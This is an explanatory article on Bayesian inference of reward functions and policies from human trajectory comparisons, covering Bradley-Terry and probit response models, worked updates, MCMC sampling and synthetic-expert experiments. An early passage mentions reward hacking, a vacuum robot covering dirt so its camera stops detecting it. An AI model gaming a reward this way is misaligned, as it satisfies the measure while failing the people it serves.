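# Bayesian inference of reward functions from trajectory preferences, and policies from the MAP estimate

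## Preferences, rewards and Bayes' rule

Bayesian preference learning methods infer what a person wants a robot or computer program to do. The person watches two short pieces of behaviour and says which is better. A learning algorithm turns the answers into a probability distribution over what the person might want, and often acts on the most probable hypothesis, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

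An engineer ordinarily writes the reward down in advance, and it is easy to write the wrong one. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera no longer detects dirt, so it can collect the full reward by covering the dirt up. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores highly on the stated reward but badly on what the person wants. Trade-offs are also hard to specify. Hardly anyone could say how many seconds of journey time an extra metre of clearance from a lorry is worth, though most passengers could watch two overtakings and say which they would rather have sat through.

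### A driving robot in formal terms

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway is at each moment in some state $s$ (its own position, heading and speed, and those of nearby cars) and takes an action $a$ (an amount of steering, throttle or brake). A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The definition in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also includes a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ that scores each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

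A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the car follows its policy for $H$ steps, the result is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$. A short piece of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Here the car has states, actions and perhaps a simulator, but no reward function. That has to come from the passenger.

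A reward function for motorway driving could take almost any form, so many methods first restrict the possibilities. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, describe a trajectory in their driving simulator by four numerical features: distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading angle, and smallest distance to another vehicle. They assume that the return is a weighted sum, $R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$, where $\Phi(\tau)$ lists the features and $w$ lists the weights. An engineer picks the features, so only the four weights are unknown. If the passenger cares about something missing from the list, no number of answers will reveal it, and Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, warn that hand-coded features can produce models that fail to capture a user's preferences.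 The example below uses just two features, speed and distance to the nearest car.

In a preference query, the passenger watches two trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and says which is better. Both normally start from the same state. Wirth and colleagues point out that otherwise the passenger might prefer one trajectory because of its starting state, while the algorithm attributes the preference to the driving. In 2017, they knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting states.

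### Why ask for comparisons

The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration, in which the person drives the car or moves the robot arm, carries far more. Comparisons are useful because an expert who cannot produce a behaviour may still recognise it, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli argued in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues name a robot arm with many joints and an aggressive driving manoeuvre as things people find hard to demonstrate. They add that people also struggle to assign a numerical reward to an action or a trajectory.

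Even when people can easily demonstrate a task, their demonstrations may not show what they prefer. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route, then brought them back as passengers in a simulated autonomous car. The car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and the passenger's own. Participants did not know that their own style was among them. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, but that belief had little relation to which style was actually theirs. A car that copied their driving would often have given them a ride they liked less. How people drive is evidently an unreliable guide to how they want to be driven, although a study of 15 students using a classroom projection screen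 cannot establish how large the difference is on real roads.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two kinds of input on a physical robot arm. Each of 15 people trained it once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They judged the arm better at the task when it had been trained with comparisons. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, but there was no clear sign that they found the comparisons easier. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each query, and several people complained about the wait. The result supports adding comparisons to a demonstration more directly than replacing demonstrations altogether.

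A learner could also query preferences between single actions, such as braking now or changing lane, but to answer well, the passenger would have to foresee where each action leads. Whole trajectories show the outcome, which is why Wirth and colleagues consider them the least demanding thing to compare. The algorithm then has the difficult task of working out which moments of a trajectory led to the preference.

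### From answers to a posterior

The learner begins with a prior, $p(w)$, a probability distribution over weight vectors before any answers come in. It also needs a response model, $p(y \mid \tau_1, \tau_2, w)$, the probability that a person with weights $w$ gives answer $y$. For an answer already in hand, the response model supplies the likelihood of each $w$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior. For a set $D$ of $N$ queries and answers,

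$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid \tau_1^i, \tau_2^i, w),$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". The product assumes that, given $w$, each answer depends only on its own query, so the passenger does not get tired or try to stay consistent with what they said earlier. It also lets the learner take answers one at a time, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next query. For continuous weights the constant is an integral that usually has no closed form, and researchers draw samples from the posterior instead. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a Gaussian prior centred on zero: before any answers no feature counts as good or bad, and very large weights are improbable.

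The prevalent response model is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R_w(\tau_1) - R_w(\tau_2)]\right)}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $R_w$ is the return under weights $w$. The log-odds of preferring $\tau_1$ equal the difference in returns times $\beta$, which measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher return. At $\beta = 0$ the answers are random and the learner learns nothing from them, while at very large $\beta$ the person almost never errs. In between, mistakes are most common when the returns are close. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. If $\beta = 1$ and each mile per hour is worth one unit of return, the passenger picks the better option with probability 0.55, so the answer barely changes the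 posterior.

Many papers leave $\beta$ out, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, which amounts to setting it to 1. This makes no difference if the weights can take any size, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every weight gives the same probabilities. The answers therefore determine only the product of $\beta$ and the weights. The value of $\beta$ matters when something else fixes the scale of the weights, such as a prior, or the rule in Bıyık and colleagues that the weight vector has length at most 1. Choosing $\beta$ is then a substantive assumption about how noisy people are. Adding the same amount to both returns also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward.

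### One update, worked through

Suppose the passenger cares only about speed, $w_A = (1, 0)$, or only about distance to the nearest car, $w_B = (0, 1)$. Each hypothesis has prior probability 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The passenger watches two merges. The first is two units faster than the second and passes one unit closer to the nearest car, so the feature difference $\Phi(\tau_1) - \Phi(\tau_2)$ is $(2, -1)$.

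Under $w_A$ the first merge is ahead by 2 units of return, and the probability of the answer "first is better" is $1/(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.881$. Under $w_B$ it is behind by 1, and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{1}) = 0.269$. The passenger says that the first is better. Then

$$p(w_A \mid \text{first}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.881}{0.5 \times 0.881 + 0.5 \times 0.269} = 0.766,$$

which leaves 0.234 for $w_B$. The clearance hypothesis survives because a person who cared only about clearance would still pick the faster merge about one time in four.

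If the passenger answers the same query the same way again, the probability of $w_A$ rises to 0.915. If the passenger instead picks the second, slower merge, it drops to 0.348, below its prior value. The opposite answers do not cancel because a passenger who wants speed picks the slower merge less often (with probability 0.119) than one who wants clearance picks the faster merge (0.269).

The size of the update also depends heavily on the assumed $\beta$. The first answer raises $w_A$ to only 0.537 with $\beta = 0.1$, but to 0.993 with $\beta = 5$. A learner that assumes people are very reliable will be nearly certain after one answer, even when that answer was a mistake.

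### From a distribution to a single guess

Several estimates reduce the evidence to one weight vector. The maximum likelihood estimate is the hypothesis that makes the observed answers most probable, without using a prior. The MAP estimate is the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability or, for continuous weights, the highest posterior density. The posterior mean is the average of all hypotheses, weighted by posterior probability.

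After the first answer above, the maximum likelihood and MAP estimates are both $w_A$, because the prior was even. If the prior probability of $w_A$ had been only 0.2, its posterior probability would be 0.450, and the MAP estimate would be $w_B$. The maximum likelihood estimate would still be $w_A$. If $w$ can be any vector, a single answer has no maximum likelihood estimate, because ever larger weights in the direction $(2, -1)$ push the probability of that answer towards 1 without reaching it. A Gaussian prior makes such large weights improbable and keeps the MAP estimate finite.

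With the even prior, the posterior mean is $(0.766, 0.234)$. It describes a passenger who wants mostly speed and some clearance, which matches neither hypothesis. The mean is still meaningful when the reward is linear in the weights, because each trajectory's return under the mean weights is then its expected return under the posterior. The MAP estimate ignores the 23 per cent chance that the passenger cares only about clearance, so it is safer when the posterior has one narrow peak.

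### A short history

Two groups introduced preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had a robot demonstrate a policy, asked an expert to rank it against earlier ones, fitted an estimate of return to the rankings, and used that estimate to find the next policy to demonstrate. Cheng et al. (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, added preference learning to an existing algorithm that improves a policy in rounds. The same year, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, computed a posterior over reward functions from an agent's observed behavior rather than from pairwise comparisons. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to trajectory comparisons, with policies as the hypotheses. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues learned reward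 functions for driving from comparisons that their algorithm chose, and Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train a neural network to predict reward, then trained a policy on its output. Researchers now often cite Christiano and colleagues' paper as a founding work of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that Kaufmann and colleagues credit with a decisive role in training large language models.

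### What the learner infers

Wirth and colleagues sort the field by what the learner infers from the comparisons: a policy, a reward function (which they call a "utility function"), or a predictor of preferences. The methods' names can be misleading. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* first infers an estimate of return from the expert's rankings and only then learns a policy.

In the worked example, the learner inferred a reward function, but the car still needs a planning or reinforcement learning step to turn that function into a driving policy. Any error in the estimated reward carries over into the policy. The advantage of estimating a reward is that the learner can score trajectories the passenger has never seen. Wirth and colleagues note that the estimate only has to lead to the same optimal policy as the passenger's real motives, not reproduce them.

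A preference predictor takes two options and outputs which one the person would choose, without scoring either. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Fürnkranz and colleagues that trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions. In any state, each classifier's output counts as a vote, and the policy takes the action with the most votes. A preference predictor can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which are impossible to reproduce by giving each option a single score.

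A learner can infer a policy without inferring a reward function. Its hypotheses are then driving policies, and the car could follow the MAP estimate immediately. Wilson and colleagues take this approach. Their response model assumes that the person tends to prefer whichever trajectory looks more like what an unknown target policy would have done from the same starting point, so it does not use a difference in returns.

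## Inferring a target policy from comparisons

In Wilson and colleagues' model, the target policy is the way of driving the passenger has in mind. Each hypothesis about this policy is a vector $\theta$ that determines the probability of every action in every state.

The two clips in a query start from the same state and last $K$ steps, usually a small fraction of the whole task. Akrour and colleagues' earlier method needed trajectories long enough to show how often a policy visits each kind of state, whereas Wilson and colleagues wanted clips that a person could judge easily. In their bicycle-balancing task, a full ride lasts 30,000 steps and a clip lasts 300, a few seconds of riding.

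### The response model

The difference between two trajectories is the distance between their states plus the distance between their actions, added up over the time steps:

$$f(\tau, \tau') = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left( \lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert \right).$$

The bars denote ordinary straight-line distance between vectors. A policy can produce many different trajectories from the same state, since both its actions and the environment may be random, so the distance between a clip and a policy is an average:

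$$d(\tau, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau^* \sim \theta}\left[ f(\tau, \tau^*) \right],$$

where $\tau^*$ is a $K$-step trajectory that the policy generates from the clip's own starting state.

A person who never erred would always pick the clip with the smaller $d$. To allow for mistakes, Wilson and colleagues add a normally distributed error, with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, to the comparison. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances of the two clips from the target policy, then

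$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\left( \frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma_r} \right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose that the first merge is at distance 2.0 from what the passenger has in mind, the second is at 3.5, and $\sigma_r = 1$. The passenger prefers the first with probability $\Phi(1.5) = 0.933$. (The survey by Wirth and colleagues prints this formula with the distances swapped and an extra $\sqrt{2}$ in the denominator. With the swap, people would prefer the clip that looks less like their target.)

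The $\Phi$ curve is S-shaped, like the Bradley-Terry curve, but it flattens out much faster. When two clips differ by 4 units, a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ picks the worse one about once in 55 times, compared with about once in 30,000 times under $\Phi$ with $\sigma_r = 1$. Under $\Phi$, one careless answer about an obvious pair can therefore nearly rule out a policy that every other answer supports.

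The distance is summed over steps, so the person also appears more reliable on longer clips. An average gap of 0.01 per step adds up to about 0.1 over ten steps, which gives the person a 0.54 probability of picking the better clip. Over 300 steps, the gap adds up to about 3 and the probability rises to 0.999. Wilson and colleagues used clips of both lengths and kept $\sigma_r = 1$ for both.

The model's probabilities also depend on the choice of units. If an engineer records the car's speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, every difference in speed becomes 3.6 times as large, while differences in steering angle stay the same. The model then gives different probabilities for the same passenger's answers. Wirth and colleagues object that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many domains, especially when states have many dimensions or are not continuous.

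### A posterior over policies

In the experiments, $\theta$ holds the weights of a softmax policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\phi(s) \cdot \theta_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\phi(s) \cdot \theta_b)}.$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state, such as position and velocity, and each action $a$ has its own weights, $\theta_a$. The action with the highest weighted sum is the most likely. If all the weights are zero, every action is equally likely, and very large weights make the policy almost deterministic.

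The prior is an independent Gaussian on each weight, with mean 0 and variance 2. Before any answers, the most probable target is therefore a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. A prior is needed because adding the same vector to every $\theta_a$ leaves all the action probabilities unchanged, so no number of answers could distinguish between the resulting sets of weights.

Write $y_i = 1$ if the person preferred the first clip in query $i$ and $y_i = 0$ if they preferred the second. The posterior is

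$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(z_i)^{y_i} \left(1 - \Phi(z_i)\right)^{1 - y_i}, \qquad z_i = \frac{d_2^i - d_1^i}{\sigma_r}.$$

In a one-step example, there are two actions, 0 and 1, at distance 1 from each other, and the target policy picks action 0 with probability 0.6. A clip of action 0 is at expected distance 0.4 from the target, and a clip of action 1 is at expected distance 0.6. With $\sigma_r = 1$, the person prefers the clip of action 0 with probability $\Phi(0.2) = 0.579$. If the target policy always picked action 0, this probability would be $\Phi(1) = 0.841$. Given enough answers, the learner can tell the two targets apart by how often the person prefers the clip of action 0.

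It can do this only because the engineer fixes $\sigma_r$ in advance. A person whose target always picks action 0, but who answers less reliably, with $\sigma_r = 5$, also prefers action 0 with probability $\Phi(0.2) = 0.579$. A learner that assumes $\sigma_r = 1$ would mistake this person's errors for a wish for variety and, after many answers, would pick action 1 about four times in ten. This noise does less damage when the learner infers a reward function, because it shrinks the estimated weights, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best.

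### Sampling with a simulated puck

Wilson and colleagues sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that need the density only up to a constant. The simplest of these proposes a small random change to $\theta$, then accepts or rejects it according to how the density changes. This random walk explores very slowly when there are dozens of parameters. Wilson and colleagues use a faster algorithm, which they call by its original name, Hybrid Monte Carlo. In *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, Neal (2011) prefers "Hamiltonian Monte Carlo", which has the same initials and describes the method better.

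Neal compares the algorithm to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is $\theta$, and the height of the surface is $U(\theta) = -\log p(\theta \mid D)$, up to a constant, so probable policies lie in the valleys. Each iteration begins with a push in a random direction: the algorithm draws a momentum vector $m$ from a Gaussian. It then simulates the puck's motion for a fixed number of small steps, using the slope of the surface to update the momentum and the momentum to update the position. If the puck ends at $\theta'$ with momentum $m'$, the algorithm accepts $\theta'$ as the next sample with probability

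$$\min\left[1,\ \exp\left(H(\theta, m) - H(\theta', m')\right)\right], \qquad H(\theta, m) = U(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2,$$

and otherwise stays at $\theta$. An exact simulation would conserve the total energy $H$, and every proposal would pass. The acceptance test corrects for the error that comes from moving in finite steps.

Momentum lets the puck travel a long way in one direction before the next random push. In Neal's illustration with two strongly correlated variables, the algorithm rejected 9 per cent of its proposals, each the result of 20 small steps. A random walk with steps of similar size rejected 37 per cent and moved a much shorter distance in the same number of steps.

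Neal's energy is minus the log posterior, so probable policies have low energy. But Wilson and colleagues use "energy function" for the log posterior itself, so they look for the sample that maximises it.

### The gradient of the distance

To move the puck, the algorithm needs the gradient of the log posterior. The prior contributes $-\theta_i / 2$ for each parameter. An answer in favour of the first clip contributes

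$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log \Phi(z) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(z)}{\Phi(z)} \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_r} \left( \frac{\partial d_2}{\partial \theta_i} - \frac{\partial d_1}{\partial \theta_i} \right),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(z)$ is the standard normal density. The derivatives of $d$ are harder, because $d$ is an average over trajectories whose probabilities themselves depend on $\theta$. Written as an integral,

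$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} d(\tau, \theta) = \int f(\tau, \tau^*)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} p(\tau^* \mid \theta)\, d\tau^*.$$

Only $p$ depends on $\theta$, so the derivative leaves $f$ alone. The derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$. Replacing $\partial p$ with $p\, \partial \log p$ turns the integral back into an average:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} d(\tau, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau^* \sim \theta}\left[ f(\tau, \tau^*)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log p(\tau^* \mid \theta) \right].$$

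This is the log-derivative trick. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists the score function estimator, the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE as names for estimators built on it.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the derivative because they do not contain $\theta$. With $N$ simulated trajectories $\tau^*_1, \ldots, \tau^*_N$, the estimate is

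$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} d(\tau, \theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} f(\tau, \tau^*_l) \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log \pi(a^*_{l,t} \mid s^*_{l,t}, \theta).$$

The learner has to be able to run the simulator, but it does not need the simulator's transition probabilities. For a softmax policy, the last derivative with respect to the weights of action $b$ is $(1 - \pi(b \mid s, \theta))\,\phi(s)$ if the simulated action was $b$, and $-\pi(b \mid s, \theta)\,\phi(s)$ if it was not.

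Wilson and colleagues print this gradient with a minus sign in front, which does not follow from their definition of $d$. The one-step example shows the error. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of action 0, which has probability 0.6. The distance from a clip of action 0 is one minus that probability, so its derivative is $-0.6 \times 0.4 = -0.24$. The derivative is negative because making action 0 more likely brings the policy closer to the clip. In the log-derivative formula, only simulations that picked action 1 contribute, since the others are at distance zero. They have probability 0.4 and distance 1, and the derivative of the log-probability of action 1 is $-0.6$, so the formula without the minus sign also gives $-0.24$, while the printed version gives $+0.24$.

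With the wrong sign, the answers would push the puck towards policies that contradict them. The acceptance test would still correct for this in principle, but it would reject many proposals. Since the experiments worked, the minus sign is probably an error in the write-up and not in the program.

The simulations require a lot of computation. Each query has its own starting state, so every answer needs its own set of simulations, and the learner must run a fresh set whenever the puck moves. With 50 answers, 100 simulations for each and 20 steps per proposal, a single proposal takes about 100,000 short simulations. The paper does not report $N$. Subtracting a well-chosen constant from $f$ makes each estimate less noisy, so the learner can use fewer simulations. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the derivative of the log-probability averages to zero.

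Noise in the gradient need not distort the samples. Neal notes that the puck's path can be approximate as long as the acceptance test uses the exact density. Here, though, the density also depends on $d$, which simulation only estimates. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) points out that posterior inference can use random estimates that are unbiased for the density or its logarithm. Putting a noisy distance into $\Phi$ gives an unbiased estimate of neither, because $\Phi$ is curved. If the true value of $z$ is 1.5 and the simulation error has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated probabilities average 0.856, but the correct value is 0.933. On average, simulation noise makes the person look less reliable than the model assumes. More simulations reduce the error, but Wilson and colleagues do not discuss its size.

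### Running the MAP policy

Wilson and colleagues generate a large set of samples, keep the one with the highest posterior density, and run it. In each state, the program computes the softmax probabilities and draws an action. The method uses no reinforcement learning. They mention averaging over the posterior as an alternative, but their experiments use only the best sample, which they call the MAP policy.

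When there are many parameters, the sample with the highest posterior density only roughly approximates the MAP estimate. In high dimensions, almost all of a distribution's probability lies away from its peak, so samples rarely fall near it. The best of 10,000 independent samples from a 100-dimensional Gaussian typically has less than a billionth of the density at the peak. The policy used to ride the bicycle has 100 parameters, so it was probably some way from the true MAP estimate. A few steps of gradient ascent from the best sample, using the gradient that the sampler already computes, would get closer.

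Leaving out reinforcement learning creates other difficulties. The simulator must be able to start repeatedly from any state that appears in a query, which is impossible with a physical car in motorway traffic. An engineer must also supply a distribution of sensible starting states for the queries and choose the features $\phi(s)$, with no guarantee that any setting of the weights will produce the behaviour the person wants. The policies in the experiments have between 12 and 100 parameters. Wirth and colleagues write that methods that search directly among policy parameters can usually handle only about a hundred, although they add that engineers already know good compact policies for many robotics problems.

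In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) later showed that this approach can work without a simulator. They also score a policy by its distances from the preferred and rejected clips, but they compare only actions, so the policy never has to visit a state outside the data. At each state in a clip, they take the expected distance between the recorded action and the action the policy would choose, then average over the clip. They replace $\Phi$ with a logistic curve and the posterior with a single neural network policy. They also used up to a few hundred human comparisons per task to train a preference predictor, which labelled a much larger set of recorded behaviour. On simulated walking, hand-manipulation and kitchen tasks, the policy did as well as or better than methods that fit a reward first.

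If a score depends only on the difference between a policy's distances to two clips, the policy can drift away from both by the same amount without penalty. An and colleagues ran into this problem and added a correction that lowers the score when both distances grow. Wilson and colleagues' likelihood also depends only on this difference, but there it makes sense, because a passenger may dislike both merges and still find one closer to what they had in mind.

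### In what sense the target policy is a reward

The negative distance, $-d(\tau, \theta)$, fits a broad definition of a reward function. It scores whole trajectories, and the person is more likely to prefer the one with the higher score. It also splits into a sum over time steps, as a return does, although the score of a state and action depends on the time step and on where the clip began. An engineer could use reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise this function.

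The algorithm would not, in general, return the target policy. In the one-step example, the target picks action 0 with probability 0.6 and action 1 with probability 0.4. A policy that always picks action 0 differs from the target's choice 40 per cent of the time, so its expected distance is 0.40. Two independent runs of the target policy differ when one picks 0 and the other picks 1, which has probability $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. The target policy therefore scores worse than always picking action 0 on the measure that is supposed to express what the person wants.

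This problem is well known in the grading of probability forecasts. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains that a forecaster graded only on expected distance from the outcome does best by putting all the probability on a single point. The energy score fixes this by subtracting a second term. In the version given in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), the score is the expected distance from the outcome minus half the expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast, and lower is better. The policy that always picks 0 still scores 0.40, because its draws never differ. The target policy scores $0.48 - 0.24 = 0.24$, which is lower than any other mixture of the two actions. However, a function that scores one trajectory at a time cannot supply the second term, because that term depends on how spread out the policy's behaviour is.

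Expected distance can also produce preferences that nobody holds. Suppose that a lorry has broken down in the road and the target policy steers two metres to the left of its centre half the time and two metres to the right the other half. If distance is the difference in the car's sideways position as it reaches the lorry, a clip of the car passing on the left is 0 metres from half of the target's trajectories and 4 metres from the rest, an average of 2. A clip of the car driving straight into the lorry is 2 metres from all of them, so under the model the passenger has no preference between the two clips.

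Later work found a policy-based score that avoids the conflict. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes Contrastive Preference Learning, a 2023 method that scores each action in a clip by the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy, times a constant. The method's framework also adds a bonus for randomness to the objective. With a constant of 1, the policy that always picks 0 in the one-step example scores $\log 0.6 = -0.51$ and gets no bonus. The target policy has a lower average score, $-0.67$, but its bonus is exactly $0.67$, so its total is zero, the highest possible. Maximising the objective therefore produces the target policy. The score also handles the lorry better, since steering straight at it scores very low when the optimal policy almost never does so.

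A posterior over policies can avoid the conflict. Tolpin defines one for problems in which the reward is already known. It sets the log-density of each deterministic policy equal to its expected return, so it peaks at the policy with the highest expected return. Wilson and colleagues' posterior peaks at the policy that best accounts for the answers, given the prior, regardless of that policy's expected distance.

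If the target policy and the environment are both deterministic, the target always reproduces its own trajectory, so its distance is zero and no other policy can do better. The more random the target, the more it matters whether the person wants that randomness. A passenger who is happy for the car to go either side of the lorry still wants it to choose one. Running the target policy does that, whereas minimising the distance may not. If the apparent randomness only reflects the passenger's unreliable answers, a policy that always takes the more probable action would serve them better.

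### Experiments with a synthetic expert

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems, all standard in reinforcement learning.

| Task | What the policy controls | Parameters | Clip length $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Torque at the hip of a two-link robot that must swing up into a handstand | 12 | 10 |
| Mountain car | Acceleration of a car too weak to climb a hill without a run-up | 16 | 10 |
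| Cart-pole | Pushes to a cart that must keep a pole upright | 12 | 10 or 20 |
| Bicycle | Handlebar torque and the rider's lean | 100 | 300 |

The expert was a program rather than a person. For each task, the authors designed a near-optimal target policy by hand. The program measured how far each clip was from the target policy's own trajectories, then sampled its answer from the response model. The learner saw only these answers. To measure progress, the authors ran the MAP policy in the task and recorded its expected return under the task's usual reward, which the learner could not access. In the mountain car task, for example, this reward penalises every step the car takes to reach the top.

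According to the paper, the method learned the target policy in all four tasks, even when the queries were random. For each random query, the learner drew a starting state and two policies from the prior, then showed the expert a clip of each policy. About 25 such queries were enough in acrobot, but mountain car and cart-pole needed many more. The paper's two strategies for choosing queries helped most in those two tasks.

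In the acrobot experiment, the 25 two-way answers carry at most 25 bits, or about two bits for each of the 12 parameters, which is too little to determine the target policy precisely. Many settings of the weights evidently swing the robot up about equally well. A high return shows that the learner found one of them, which is what a user would care about, but it is weak evidence that the posterior had concentrated near the target.

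In the bicycle task, the usefulness of the comparisons depended partly on the choice of starting states. From most positions the bicycle goes into a spiral that no policy can correct, so two clips look much the same whichever policies produced them. The experiment therefore used only starting states close to balance, where the effects of a poor policy soon show. Generating useful queries thus required a fair amount of prior knowledge about riding a bicycle.

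The text and the figure caption differ on two details of the experiments. The number of runs per learning curve is 20 in the text and 50 in the caption, and the cart-pole clips are 10 steps long in the text and 20 in the caption. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which values to use.

A more important limitation is that the expert was synthetic. It measured similarity with the learner's own distance function and made exactly the kind of errors the learner expected, so the experiments show that the inference works when the response model is correct. They could not show what happens when a person ignores most of a clip, or prefers a clip because it avoids hitting the lorry. Christiano and colleagues later criticized the method for its lack of real human answers.

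## Inferring an explicit reward function: linear and Gaussian process models

Wilson and colleagues' learner needs a simulator to test each candidate policy against the answers. If the hypotheses are reward functions instead, the learner can use each one to score a clip directly. The simplest reward function is the weighted sum of features from the motorway example, $R_w(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for these methods, calls linearity a common assumption that keeps Bayesian learning tractable.

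### A posterior with one peak

Once the person has answered a query, the learner needs to store only the answer and the difference between the two clips' features, $\psi = \Phi(\tau_1) - \Phi(\tau_2)$. Let $y = +1$ if the person preferred $\tau_1$ and $y = -1$ if they preferred $\tau_2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the log posterior is

$$\log p(w \mid D) = \log p(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + \exp(-y_i\, w \cdot \psi_i)\right) + \text{constant}.$$

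With a Gaussian or uniform prior, this function is concave, meaning that along any straight line it bends downwards or stays straight. Along a unit vector $v$, answer $i$ contributes $-p_i(1 - p_i)(v \cdot \psi_i)^2$ to the second derivative, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives that answer. This contribution is never positive. A Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$ adds $-1/s^2$ to the second derivative, so the total is always negative and the posterior has exactly one peak. A uniform prior over the ball $\lVert w \rVert \le 1$ adds a constant to the function inside the ball and minus infinity outside it. This keeps the function concave because the straight line between any two points of the ball lies inside the ball.

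Statisticians call such a posterior log-concave. It has a single peak, so simple gradient ascent will find the MAP estimate and a sampler cannot get stuck on a minor peak. A posterior over policies is not guaranteed to have this shape. After only a handful of answers, the peak of the reward posterior is usually still very broad.

A log-concave posterior also cannot have separate peaks for conflicting preferences. If two passengers share the car, one wanting only speed and the other only clearance, and the learner pools their answers, the posterior will peak at a compromise that may suit neither. For the same reason, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which fits a single-peaked Gaussian posterior to neural reward functions, is meant mainly for one person's preferences.

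### Sampling with the adaptive Metropolis algorithm

Sadigh and colleagues sample the weights with the adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which needs no gradients and is a refined version of the random walk that Wilson and colleagues avoided. From the current weights $w$, the algorithm takes a random Gaussian step to $w'$ and accepts it with probability $\min[1,\ p(w' \mid D)/p(w \mid D)]$. It always rejects proposals outside the unit ball because they have zero density.

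The algorithm adapts the shape of its steps to the posterior. After several queries about speed and few about heading, the posterior is narrow in one direction and wide in another. Steps of equal size in all directions would be too long for the narrow direction or too short for the wide one, so the algorithm estimates the covariance of the samples it has drawn so far and scales its steps to match.

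Each proposal takes little computation. With 50 answers and four features, the learner multiplies 200 pairs of numbers and adds up the results, whereas a proposal in the target-policy method could take 100,000 short simulations.

Sadigh and colleagues start from a uniform prior over the unit ball and the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$. To speed up the sampling, they then replace the Bradley-Terry likelihood with

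$$\tilde{p}(y \mid w) = \min\left(1,\ \exp(y\, w \cdot \psi)\right).$$

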